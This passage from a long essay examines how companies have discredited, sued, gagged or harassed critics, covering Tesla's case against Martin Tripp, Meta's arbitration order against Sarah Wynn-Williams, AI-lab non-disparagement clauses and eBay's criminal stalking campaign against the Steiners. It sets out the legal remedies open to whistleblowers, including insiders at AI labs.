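Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist who has written about whistleblowing for decades, uses the word "backfire" for an attack that rebounds on the attacker. In *Justice Ignited* (2007) he argues that an attack backfires only if people see it as unjust and news of it reaches enough of them. Powerful attackers therefore try to limit outrage by hiding what they did, devaluing the target, reinterpreting events, steering complaints into official procedures that look fair but are slow, and intimidating or rewarding the people involved. Martin, Paula McDonald and Tina Graham later applied the idea to sexual harassment. Harsey and Freyd note that this account of "outrage management" closely matches the denials and personal attacks in DARVO.

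GM failed to keep its investigation of Nader secret because his friends and the Senate guards noticed the detectives. GM then called the inquiry routine, but the questions had been too personal for that to be convincing. Nader was also a congressional witness, which gave senators their own reason to be angry. Brown & Williamson's attempt to discredit Wigand depended on reporters accepting its version. Reporters checked it and published what they found, so readers learned about the dossier and its weaknesses at the same time.

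Wigand's claims also had support that did not depend on his character. A paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents, and scientists at the University of California published analyses of them in 1995. Even a reader who thought Wigand was lying could see from the company's papers that its staff had discussed nicotine as an addictive drug decades earlier. Nader's book likewise relied on engineering papers and court records that anyone could look up.

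Martin's account explains failed campaigns better than it predicts them. Attackers use the same methods when they succeed, and people seldom write books about silenced critics. Nader and Wigand are famous partly because the campaigns against them failed, so their cases are weak evidence of how often such campaigns work. Both cases fit Martin's advice to targets, which is to document the attack, make it public early and not rely on official bodies alone.

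Insiders at AI labs may find that advice hard to follow. The records that could back up a safety report, such as test results, agents' logs and internal messages, are usually confidential, so the company can truthfully accuse a worker who copies them of breaching confidentiality. If the worker leaves them behind, the public has only the worker's word to go on, and the company has much more to gain by attacking the worker's character.

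## Public accusations and bans on replying: Martin Tripp at Tesla, Sarah Wynn-Williams at Meta

Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, copied company records in 2018 to back up what he told a reporter. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accused him of sabotage, and Tesla sued him. Tripp answered his accusers in public and sued them for defamation, but he lost. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, published a memoir in 2025 about the company, now called Meta. Meta called the book false, and an arbitrator barred her from promoting it or criticising the company, so she has had to leave most of what Meta said about it unanswered.

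### What Tripp gave the reporter

The most reliable account of the Tripp case is *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020), a ruling by Judge Miranda Du of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, which sets out the facts neither side disputed. Tesla hired Tripp in October 2017, and he signed several confidentiality agreements. Musk had publicly promised that Tesla would make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Tripp thought his assembly line was scrapping too much material. He argued with co-workers about it, complained to managers and emailed Musk twice. Musk replied at least once, writing that less scrap had to be a "hardcore goal". Managers disciplined Tripp at least three times for conflicts with colleagues.

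Tripp emailed several reporters on 27 May 2018 and asked them to keep him anonymous. He wrote that the factory produced far more scrap than Tesla had admitted, that the company was further from its target than Musk had said, and that changes made for speed had caused safety problems such as smoking batteries. He then sent photographs and production figures to Linette Lopez of Business Insider, who published articles on 4 and 6 June, the days before and after Tesla's annual shareholder meeting. Tesla told her that high scrap rates were normal at this stage and that no damaged batteries had gone into finished cars.

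Tripp took his claims to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only after Tesla had dismissed him. According to Fortune (2018), he told the SEC that Tesla had overstated weekly Model 3 production by as much as 44% and had installed batteries with puncture holes. Tesla called his claims "easily disprovable" and "grossly exaggerated". The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether his claims about the scrap or the batteries were true.

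Musk ordered an investigation into the leak. Tesla's security staff compared the published figures with the logs of its production software and found that Tripp had looked them up. When they interviewed him on 14 and 15 June, he first denied being the source, then admitted it and said he knew he was not allowed to share the information.

Just before midnight on 17 June, Musk emailed the whole company, accusing an unnamed employee of "extensive and damaging sabotage". He wrote that the employee had changed code in the production software and sent sensitive data to unknown third parties. He added that many organisations wanted Tesla to die, including oil companies and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Tesla dismissed Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day.

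### The shooting tip

On the morning of the lawsuit, Tripp told Musk in an email that Musk had "what's coming" to him for lying to the public and investors. Musk replied that threats would only make things worse for Tripp, and each called the other a horrible human being. That afternoon someone who claimed to be a friend of Tripp rang a Tesla call centre and said Tripp was "extremely volatile" and heavily armed. Tesla's security staff told the police and Musk about the call. Musk then told a Guardian reporter that Tripp "was going to come back and shoot people".

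Officers found Tripp that evening outside a casino in Reno, unarmed and crying. They decided he was not a threat and told Tesla so at 7:19 p.m. Over the next two days, Tesla's press staff still sent reporters a statement that a friend of Tripp's had warned that Tripp would come to the factory to "shoot the place up". They said Tesla had notified the police but left out what the police had concluded. Fortune (2018) printed the statement alongside the sheriff's finding that there was "no credible threat", but readers of other outlets may have seen only Tesla's version.

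The sheriff, Gerald Antinoro, said in Bloomberg Businessweek's *When Elon Musk Tried to Destroy a Tesla Whistleblower* that the caller had called Tripp volatile but had not said Tripp was on his way to shoot anyone. Antinoro also said that after the police cleared Tripp, Tesla asked him to issue a press release about the threat, and he refused. He stopped looking for the caller when Tesla declined to make available a colleague of Tripp's who might have made the call. Tripp suggested to the police that Musk might be behind the call, but nobody has produced evidence for that or publicly identified the caller.

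Tesla was right to pass the warning to the police, and Tripp's email that morning gave the company some reason to take the call seriously. But repeating the story to reporters after the police had cleared him did nothing to protect the factory's workers.

Some of the surveillance allegations come from Sean Gouthro, then the factory's security manager. In 2019 he told the SEC that Tesla's investigators had hacked Tripp's phone, had him followed and misled the police about it. He told Businessweek that on the day of the tip he called private detectives Tesla had on retainer. He said they found Tripp before the police did, and that his boss told him not to tell the police. He also said he had seen a colleague reading Tripp's texts and emails as Tripp wrote them during breaks in the interview.

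Tesla called these allegations "untrue and sensationalized", without discussing specifics, and said that Gouthro had raised no concerns until it dismissed him for poor performance. He says that his reviews were mostly good. His account of the detectives is stronger evidence than his account of the hacking, because he says he called the detectives himself but did not know how his colleague had got the messages. Tesla had recently taken Tripp's laptop for a secret forensic check, which might be how the colleague got them. Another former security employee, Karl Hansen, had already told the SEC that Tesla spied on employees' devices, according to Fortune (2019). This only partly supports Gouthro's account, because the same lawyer represented both men and the sheriff had found Hansen's separate claims of drug trafficking not credible.

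### How a defamation claim works

Tripp responded to Tesla's lawsuit with a counterclaim for defamation. He added a claim for "false light", a related wrong that covers misleading portrayals. Under Nevada law, which resembles that of other American states, a person who claims defamation has to prove four things:

1. **A false statement of fact.** The defendant said something about the claimant that is damaging and can be proved false. A small error is not enough if the "gist or sting" of the statement is true.
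2. **Publication.** The defendant communicated it to at least one other person, with no legal privilege to do so. An email to staff counts. Allegations in court papers are generally privileged, so Tripp could not have sued over the wording of Tesla's lawsuit.
3. **Fault.** The defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true.
4. **Harm.** The statement damaged the claimant, though the law presumes damage for some accusations, such as serious crimes.

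The third step is much harder for public figures, who have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An ordinary person can become a "limited-purpose public figure", who has to meet this stricter test only for statements related to one controversy. To decide whether Tripp was one, Judge Du asked whether there was a public controversy, whether he had voluntarily done something to influence it, and whether the statements about him were relevant to it.

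She answered yes to all three. Investors and customers cared about Model 3 production, and Tripp had emailed reporters about it. He argued that he had asked for anonymity and that Musk had dragged him into public view, but she held that his voluntary contact with reporters was what mattered. She even found the shooting story relevant, because it was an attempt to undermine Tripp's credibility in a dispute that partly depended on whether he or Musk was telling the truth.

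That result is harsh for whistleblowers, because an insider who corrects a company's public claims has to act voluntarily, usually on a matter of public interest, and so speaking out makes a later smear harder to challenge. Judge Du's reasoning about dates is also odd. She held that Tripp was a public figure by 17 June, the day of Musk's first email, but relied partly on the lawsuit and on his public quarrel with Musk, both of which began on 20 June. But she called the facts "unique", since few technicians trade insults with a chief executive in front of the press, so other judges may rule differently when the source is quieter.

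She also found that Tripp would have lost under the ordinary test, because none of the statements he complained of was false:

| Statement | Tripp's objection | The judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's email to staff about "sabotage" | He had sabotaged nothing and changed no code | True in its gist, or exaggeration at most; he had written his own database queries |
| Musk's email to the Guardian, and Tesla's statement about the shooting tip | The caller never used the words quoted, and Tesla kept repeating the story after the police had cleared him | True, because Tesla had received a report about him |
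| Musk's tweet asking Lopez whether she had paid Tripp | The question implied that she had | An open question is neither true nor false |

Her treatment of the sabotage email illustrates the opinion defence. American courts do not treat opinions, insults or obvious exaggeration as defamatory, because nobody can prove them false. The defence also protects critics of companies, including a worker who calls a product launch reckless. But Musk's email also described changed code and data sent to third parties, details that would lead many readers to take "sabotage" literally.

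The ruling on the shooting tip is the least convincing. American courts usually hold that someone who repeats another person's accusation is as responsible for it as the first speaker, and the court did not discuss that principle. It treated the existence of the call as the gist of Tesla's statement, although most readers would probably have remembered the claim that Tripp had threatened a massacre. Tesla already knew that the police disagreed with the accusation when it sent the statement to most reporters.

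Businessweek reports that Musk also claimed on Twitter that Tripp had admitted taking bribes from Lopez. In a transcript of the interview, Tripp denies this, and Lopez also denied it. Musk had some grounds for suspicion, since Tripp had texted a friend, who was secretly reporting to Tesla, that he would "get some money" if he helped. The bribery claim was a plain statement of fact, so it might have made a better defamation case than the question to Lopez, but Tripp did not include it among the statements he challenged.

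### How the Tripp case ended

Tesla had sued Tripp for stealing trade secrets, breaching his contract and his duty of loyalty, and breaking a Nevada law on computer crime. It wanted $167 million, mostly for damage to its share price. Its expert had calculated that damage by multiplying price dips of 20 and 78 cents, on the days the articles came out, by all 170 million shares. Judge Du rejected this claim, noting that the price had recovered by the next trading day and that the expert could not say the articles had caused the dips. She let Tesla continue to seek $261,919 for the cost of its investigation, as well as punitive damages.

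Tripp parted from his lawyers in August 2020 and settled at the end of November. Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, reports that he agreed to pay Tesla $400,000, on top of a $25,000 penalty the court had already imposed for revealing information during the case. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, writes that Tripp "admitted" breaking trade-secret laws. According to Chiem's account of the court filing, Tripp agreed not to contest that he had broken them, which is a weaker concession.

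Tripp also acknowledged that a short-seller, Cable Car Capital, had paid for his counterclaims. This lends some support to Musk's talk of short-sellers, but the counterclaims came after the leak, so the funding does not show that anyone had put Tripp up to leaking. Both sides promised to stop disparaging each other, but only Tripp accepted a ban on discussing his employment at Tesla. He can therefore no longer give his side of the sabotage accusation, which is still on the public record.

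### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

A "strategic lawsuit against public participation", or SLAPP, is a suit brought mainly to exhaust a critic with costs and stress. Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws that let a defendant ask a judge to throw out such a suit early. California's law has two steps (Loeb & Loeb, 2020). The defendant must first show that the claim arises from one of four kinds of protected activity, such as speaking about a public issue. The claimant must then show a probability of winning. Otherwise, the judge strikes out the claim, and the claimant normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

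California's anti-SLAPP law helped a critic in *CoreCivic v. Candide Group* (2022). CoreCivic, a private-prison company, sued the investment firm Candide Group and its co-founder Morgan Simon for defamation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld much of the order striking out the suit and confirmed that defendants can use the California law in federal court.

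The same law can hurt the target of a smear, because the accuser can use it too. Randeep Hothi, a critic of Tesla, sued Musk for writing that he had "almost killed" Tesla employees. Musk asked the court to strike out the claim as an attempt to censor him, Courthouse News reports. The trial judge refused, and three appeal judges upheld her decision. If Musk had won, Hothi would probably have had to pay Musk's legal fees. A whistleblower who sues over an accusation may therefore need evidence that it is false almost at once, often before they can demand the company's documents.

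In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ended defendants' right to appeal immediately when a federal court denies their anti-SLAPP motion (Paulsen, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal*). A critic sued by a company may now have to pay for the whole case before a higher court reviews the motion, though someone who sues over a smear no longer has to wait for that early appeal. The losing party, Gopher Media (2026), asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the change.

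Anti-SLAPP laws would probably not have protected Tripp. He had admitted knowingly sharing information without permission, so Tesla could have shown a fair chance of winning at least part of its case. An AI company that sues over copied documents, rather than over what a worker said about them, would have the same advantage.

### Cristina Balan's claim against Tesla

Cristina Balan, an engineer who worked on the Model S, has been trying for about a decade to get a ruling on what Tesla said about her. Arise TV reports that she warned of carpets curling under the pedals and Tesla dismissed her in 2014. In InsideEVs' *'Pure Evil': Tesla Whistleblower Will Get Day In Court With Elon Musk*, she says Tesla forced her to resign by threatening to have colleagues deported. Tesla accused her of working on "secret" projects on company time.

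She sued for defamation in Seattle, and a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in court. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and sent the claim to arbitration, where someone other than a judge decides the dispute privately. According to Daily Journal's *Arbitrator dismisses defamation complaint against Tesla* (2021), the arbitrator dismissed it because California allows only one year to sue for defamation. A federal court in California then confirmed his decision.

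On 14 April 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed that confirmation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Tesla Wrongly Given Arbitration Award, Ninth Circuit Says* (2025) explains that a federal court could hear this kind of dispute only if at least $75,000 was at stake, and the arbitrator had awarded nothing. The judges decided only that the federal court had no power to confirm the award, not that the arbitrator was wrong, although InsideEVs presented the ruling as permission to sue Tesla in open court. Tesla could presumably ask a state court to confirm the arbitrator's decision. No later ruling had come to light by the start of December 2026, and nobody has yet decided whether Tesla's accusation was true.

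### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the order against her

Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. Her severance contract contained a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 Flatiron Books published her memoir, *Careless People*. In it, she described Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to bring Facebook to China and accused Joel Kaplan, by then Meta's policy chief, of inappropriate behaviour towards her.

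Meta dismissed the memoir as a "new book of old news", and former employees publicly disputed Wynn-Williams's account. The company also asked an arbitrator for an emergency order. On 12 March, the day after publication, he told her to stop disparaging Meta and, as far as she could control it, to stop "further publishing or distributing" the book. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, as saying the ruling affirmed that her "false and defamatory book should never have been published". Flatiron replied that the order did not refer to the book's claims, and that it would keep selling and promoting it.

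Stone's statement confused defamation with breach of contract. To win a defamation suit against her, Meta would have had to prove that particular statements were false and, because it is a public figure, that she made them with actual malice. To enforce a non-disparagement clause, a company only has to show that the contract is valid and that the person criticised the company, even if the criticism was true. American courts also very rarely stop anyone from speaking before a trial, whereas an arbitrator acting under a private contract stopped her within days.

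Meta could therefore call the book false without having to prove it, while Wynn-Williams could not go on television to defend a disputed passage or produce more evidence. According to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026), the book still reached number one on the bestseller list after the order, and the order probably helped sales.

The order also did not stop her from telling a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that Meta had worked with Chinese officials, including on censorship tools, while trying to enter the Chinese market. Meta said her testimony was false and that it does not operate its services in China. That September, the British MP Louise Haigh said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for every breach of the order. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta responded that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had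 to keep to it.

The arbitrator later kept the ban in force with an interim award. On 1 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sat silently through an hour-long event at the Hay literary festival in Wales. PPC Land reports that she could not nod or shake her head, and that her lawyer said the restriction covered him too. *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta*, from her British publisher, Pan Macmillan, says that Meta took legal action over this appearance, that it had "surveilled her across the UK", and that the order kept her from engaging with Parliament. These are her side's claims. "Surveilled" could mean anything from watching recordings of her public events, which a company enforcing an order might reasonably do, to having someone follow her.

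On 25 June she sued Meta in federal court in California. She wanted the judge to halt the arbitration and cancel the interim award, according to her lawyers' statement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). She also asked for a declaration that the severance agreement was unenforceable, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*. At a hearing in August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Eslinger's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (2026).

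The judge ruled for Meta on 4 September. According to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*, the judge found that Wynn-Williams had waived her right to challenge the award in court by "thoroughly" taking part in the arbitration for more than a year. People in her position face a difficult choice, because taking part can waive that right, but an arbitrator can usually decide a case without a party who refuses to take part. No later ruling was public by the start of December, so she remained under the ban and arbitration was the only route still open to her. No court has ruled on whether her book is accurate.

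Meta's best argument is that it paid Wynn-Williams a large sum for a promise and she kept the money. Companies would probably offer smaller settlements if they could not rely on such promises, and some departing workers would rather have the money. But she signed in 2017, and the clause still prevents her from discussing matters that legislators in two countries have asked about. A company that buys a worker's silence also knows much better than the worker what the public might later want to know.

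Facebook had responded to an earlier insider, Frances Haugen, without a gag order, leaving her free to reply. Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the press in 2021. The company said that she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. It also said that she misrepresented the documents. Her tenure and position were relevant to how much she had seen for herself, but they could not discredit the documents.

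### What OpenAI withdrew in 2024

Staff who signed OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024 could have been in much the same position as Wynn-Williams. The papers banned criticism of the company and any mention of the agreement, so if OpenAI had publicly accused a former researcher of incompetence, that person could not have replied critically or explained why.

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces OpenAI's use of non-disparagement clauses back to about 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI promised to remove the clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from those they had signed, except where the clause was mutual and also barred the company from criticising the worker. Some former staff, perhaps those who negotiated individual deals, may therefore still be barred from criticising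 OpenAI. Only five people have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them, though others may have seen no reason to announce it.

OpenAI kept the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join, so a former employee can now call the company careless but still cannot reveal the test results that would support the charge. The change was also voluntary. AIWI quotes the legal site Lawfare, which observed that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it offer such terms, and that any other AI company could offer them too.

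Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce existing ones and would let people disclose that they had signed them.

American labour law also restricts such clauses. The Future of Life Institute notes that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right of workers to organise, found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement terms illegal. Federal labour law does not protect supervisors and managers, so it would probably not have helped a director like Wynn-Williams. A California law that Ifeoma Ozoma campaigned for after leaving Pinterest applies to agreements made since the start of 2022. If an exit agreement restricts what a worker can say about the workplace, it must leave the worker free to discuss unlawful acts there. This exception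 does not cover a lawful but dangerous AI model.

### The rule against impeding reports to the SEC

In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. According to press reports at the time, they alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to SEC rewards for useful tips and to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman about the terms that month, and Senator Chuck Grassley followed in August. The SEC has not announced any action.

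The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which since 2011 has forbidden anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report counts as impeding it. The SEC does not have to show that anyone stayed silent. The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the interviews without permission. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had deterred.

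The rule covers private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. A private company can break securities law by misleading the investors who buy its shares, as OpenAI could if it lied to them about its safety testing.

But private companies do not have to publish the regular reports that listed companies file, so they make fewer formal statements that could turn out to be false. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It does not cancel the rest of a contract, and a worker who has signed an unlawful clause depends on the SEC to enforce the rule. An engineer at a private AI lab could tell the SEC that executives had hidden a failed safety test from investors, regardless of any contract she had signed.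 If the executives had told investors the truth and released the model anyway, the rule would not protect her. In either case, it would not cover a conversation with a journalist.

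## eBay's campaign against the Steiners, and the criminal and civil cases that followed

Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, have published EcommerceBytes, a news site and newsletter for online sellers, since 1999. In August 2019, members of eBay's security team threatened them on Twitter, sent live cockroaches to their house, followed their car and lied to the police about it. Seven people pleaded guilty, and eBay admitted responsibility for their actions.

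Much of the record comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Information*, the document with which federal prosecutors in Boston charged eBay in January 2024. eBay has accepted its facts as true. The *Information* refers to three senior managers only by number, but Saris (2025), the judge in the couple's civil suit, names them in *Memorandum and Order* as Devin Wenig, then eBay's chief executive; Steve Wymer, its head of communications; and Wendy Jones, who ran global operations. Prosecutors charged none of the three, and they deny any part in the campaign. Saris also draws on testimony by Jim Baugh, eBay's head of security. This testimony is less certain because Saris was deciding whether the case should go to a jury, and so had to read the evidence in the couple's favour, and because Baugh had been convicted and had a reason to share the blame.

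### What the executives wrote

In April 2019 Ina Steiner reported that Wenig earned 152 times as much as the average eBay employee. Wymer sent him the article and wrote, "We are going to crush this lady." Ten days later, angry about coverage in the Wall Street Journal, Wenig told Wymer that the newspaper was "next on the list" after Steiner. In May she revealed that Wenig had commissioned a copy of a New York pub on eBay's campus.

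This was ordinary trade reporting, and Wymer knew it. He described one of her articles that month as "shockingly reasonable", and in June he conceded that he could not complain when she pointed out "fair bumps in our road". But he had also told a public-relations consultant that he would no longer ignore her. The consultant suggested either publishing friendly material to push her articles down the search results or closing the couple's eBay accounts for breaches of the site's terms. Both options were probably lawful, though the second was petty, and eBay took neither.

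Baugh testified that Jones asked him in May to deal with the problem "off the radar" and said she did not want to know the details. On 31 May she told Wymer that Baugh had come to her with some thoughts and that she had told him to stand down. Wymer replied that she was too kind, that Ina Steiner "needs to be crushed", and that Baugh should advise him instead.

A week later Baugh sent Brian Gilbert, a retired police captain on his team, to Natick, where Gilbert scrawled "Fidomaster" on the Steiners' fence. An anonymous critic used that name to mock eBay on Twitter and comment on EcommerceBytes. Baugh later falsely told Wymer that Fidomaster was David Steiner or someone close to the couple. He told Wymer only that the trip was a "tap on the shoulder".

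On 1 August Ina Steiner wrote about eBay's lawsuit against Amazon. About half an hour later Wenig, who was on sabbatical, texted Wymer that if they were ever going to take her down, "now is the time". Wymer answered "On it" and passed the message to Baugh, adding "I want her DONE" and promising to manage any bad consequences. On 7 August Baugh asked whether neutralising the website within two weeks would be enough, and Wymer replied, "I want to see ashes."

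None of these messages mentions threats, insects or surveillance. Executives sometimes talk about crushing critics when they mean a press campaign, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Wenig's lawyers say he had only lawful action in mind. This is harder to believe of Wymer, because he gave the job to the head of security instead of his own press staff after hearing a consultant's lawful options. Baugh said that Wymer, too, had asked not to hear the specifics.

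### Threats, deliveries and surveillance

Baugh held two planning meetings on 6 August. His team bought a laptop for the campaign, paid cash for prepaid debit cards and used foreign email accounts. Stephanie Popp, a manager on the team, set up a Twitter account with a skeleton mask as its picture and posed as a seller who relied on eBay income to pay the rent. She sent Ina Steiner obscene private messages and later posted her name, age, home address and telephone number. Twitter suspended the account, so Popp opened three more and staged a public conversation in which one account asked for Steiner's address and another proposed a visit. She forwarded these posts to Baugh and Gilbert, remarking that Steiner was "really bringing out some angry Twitter users".

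To other readers, Popp's posts would have looked like complaints from the journalist's own audience. They resemble the anonymous abuse of Timnit Gebru, which nobody has traced to Google, and they show why the target of such abuse might suspect a company.

The parcels began arriving the same week. The team ordered live spiders, fly larvae, cockroaches, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. It also tried to order a pig foetus. It sent pornographic magazines in David Steiner's name to the neighbours, and a pizza, payable on delivery, to the couple's house at 4:30 a.m. Two classified advertisements on Craigslist invited strangers to the house, one for a party and one for sex.

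On 15 August Baugh flew to Boston with David Harville, another security manager, and Veronica Zea, a contract analyst. Zea had tried to register herself and Harville for a software conference as a cover story. They went to Natick to attach a tracking device to the Steiners' car, but the car was locked in the garage, so Harville bought tools to break in. They followed David Steiner around town while listening to the police radio. Over three weeks the couple left home seven times, for errands such as buying food and security equipment or meeting the police, and they stayed in on their thirty-first wedding anniversary.

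Baugh's team called the last part of the plan the "White Knight Strategy". Someone from eBay would offer the frightened couple help against the harassment to win their goodwill. Gilbert phoned them on 21 August, a few hours after Popp had posted new threats. He told his colleagues that the Steiners were "totally rattled".

The team also wanted material to discredit the Steiners. Baugh told an analyst, Stephanie Stockwell, to write a report that listed them as the company's top security threats and said they had threatened eBay and its staff, adding, "make it up". Brown & Williamson, by contrast, had searched Jeffrey Wigand's past for damaging facts. When the police became interested, Gilbert proposed bringing officers dossiers on the couple "to make them look crazy".

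### How the police traced it to eBay

The Steiners noticed the cars following them, and the Natick police began an investigation on 16 August. According to a message from Baugh, officers obtained the number plates of a couple of rental cars and traced them to his staff and their hotel. Police also looked into the prepaid card used for the pizza order. On 20 August a detective asked eBay for help, and the next morning he went to the hotel to find Zea, but Baugh was already taking her to the airport. When the detective rang her mobile, Baugh answered and pretended to be her husband.

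In a second request to eBay, police identified Zea and Harville, and on 22 August the company's lawyers opened an internal investigation. That day Gilbert met three Natick officers and told them that the pair had come for a conference and that Zea had driven to Natick on her own. Harville and Baugh told similar stories to eBay's investigators. Members of the team deleted their WhatsApp messages, and Harville handed in a work phone that was missing much of the data about the trip.

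On 23 August Baugh asked Wymer for "top cover" and assured him that the team had broken no law. They spoke for about ten minutes. When eBay's investigators copied Wymer's phones a week later, his August messages with Baugh about the Steiners were missing. Saris records that Wenig also deleted texts from this period. The deletions may have been innocent, but they left the Steiners with less evidence of what Wymer and Wenig knew.

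The Steiners could not have solved the case by themselves. The police could trace a rental car, and eBay could seize its employees' phones and question them. Federal prosecutors, who began investigating in September 2019, could compel evidence from everyone else. The prosecutors credited eBay with disclosing some evidence they had not known about.

### Seven convictions and a deferred prosecution

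All seven members of the team pleaded guilty. Baugh and Harville admitted conspiracy to stalk and stalking, and Baugh also admitted tampering with witnesses and destroying records. The other five admitted conspiring to stalk the couple online and to tamper with witnesses. Judges gave them these sentences, which come from Saris and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*, except for Gilbert's:

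| Person | Job | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh | Head of security | 57 months in prison |
| David Harville | Director of global resiliency | 24 months in prison |
| Philip Cooke | Security operations manager | 18 months in prison, then 12 months of home confinement |
| Stephanie Popp | Senior manager of global intelligence | A year and a day in prison |
| Stephanie Stockwell | Manager of global intelligence | Two years of probation, including a year of home confinement |
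| Veronica Zea | Contract analyst | Two years of probation, including a year of home confinement |
| Brian Gilbert | Special operations manager | Time served, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine |

Gilbert was the last to be sentenced. The court had postponed his case while he had treatment for cancer. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, prosecutors argued that a jail term would not account for his "grave diagnosis".

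eBay itself avoided a conviction. Under the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2024, prosecutors charged the company with six felonies and promised to hold the case back while it kept to certain terms. Four of the counts were for stalking, one was for witness tampering and one for falsifying or destroying records. eBay accepted legal responsibility for its employees' acts, paid $3 million and took on an independent monitor for three years to check its compliance programme. It also promised not to contradict the agreed facts in public. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can revive the charges and use its admissions as evidence.

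The $3 million penalty was the most the law allowed for the six offences. It was far less than the severance eBay had paid Wenig, which was more than $40 million, or $57 million according to the Steiners' civil complaint. Prosecutors noted in the agreement that eBay had not publicly reprimanded Wenig and had praised him as a "tireless advocate" for improving the business. eBay dismissed Wymer for cause, and Jones retired in 2020 with full benefits. The agreement left prosecutors free to charge individuals, but the usual five-year limit for federal charges over the events of August 2019 ran out in 2024.

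### The federal crimes, and whom they protect

The federal stalking law, section 2261A of title 18 of the US Code, has two main versions, and eBay faced both. In outline, prosecutors have to prove that:

1. the accused intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to watch them for one of those purposes;
2. the accused travelled across a state line or national border, or used the mail, the internet or another channel of interstate commerce;
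3. the accused acted against the target during or because of the journey or, where the charge is about communications, engaged in a "course of conduct", meaning at least two acts with a continuing purpose;
4. the conduct put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or caused substantial emotional distress, or was an attempt to cause such distress or reasonably likely to do so.

Baugh's flight from California satisfied the travel version of the stalking charge, and Popp's messages and the online orders satisfied the other version. Under the fourth element, prosecutors could include the wreath and the spiders. Each stalking charge carried up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former eBay Executive Pleads Guilty to His Role in Cyberstalking Campaign*.

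The law protects any person, whether or not they have reported anything, so it would cover a researcher who reported a safety failure at an AI lab, her husband, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Prosecutors do not need to show that the harassers were punishing a report, but they must prove intent to harass or intimidate. That is difficult when a company can say that it hired detectives only to gather information, as General Motors said about its investigation of Ralph Nader.

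Free speech protections also limit stalking charges. In *United States v. Cassidy* (2011), a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a charge based on thousands of tweets about a Buddhist leader because the tweets were protected speech on a public site and the leader could have avoided reading them. A prosecution over Michael Lissack's tweets about Gebru would probably have raised the same problem. If a lab merely called a former researcher dishonest in a newspaper, that would fall far short of stalking.

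Witness tampering is a narrower offence. Section 1512(b)(3) makes it a crime to threaten, intimidate, corruptly persuade or mislead someone in order to prevent or delay a federal officer or judge from receiving information about a possible federal offence. In eBay's case, the victim named in this count was the Natick detective, who was not a federal officer but could pass what he learned to the FBI. The Supreme Court held in *Fowler v. United States* (2011) that prosecutors must show a reasonable likelihood that the information would have reached a federal officer.

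An AI-lab employee could be a victim of this crime before reporting anything, if a manager threatened her to keep her from going to the FBI. But the information she would report has to concern a possible federal crime, and releasing a dangerous model may not be one. A lab that only reminds staff of their confidentiality agreements is also unlikely to be guilty, because the Supreme Court held in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that "corrupt" persuaders must know they are doing wrong.

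Section 1519 punishes anyone who destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not started yet. Because it protects the investigation, it applies whether or not anyone qualifies as a whistleblower. For people harassed by a company, it is mainly useful for preserving evidence. Baugh faced up to 20 years on each count of tampering with or destroying records, four times the maximum for stalking, and staff who wipe their phones to hide harassment risk the same penalty. A company's own leak inquiry is not in itself a federal matter, so an employee who deletes messages during one commits this offence only if he also means to obstruct a federal investigation.

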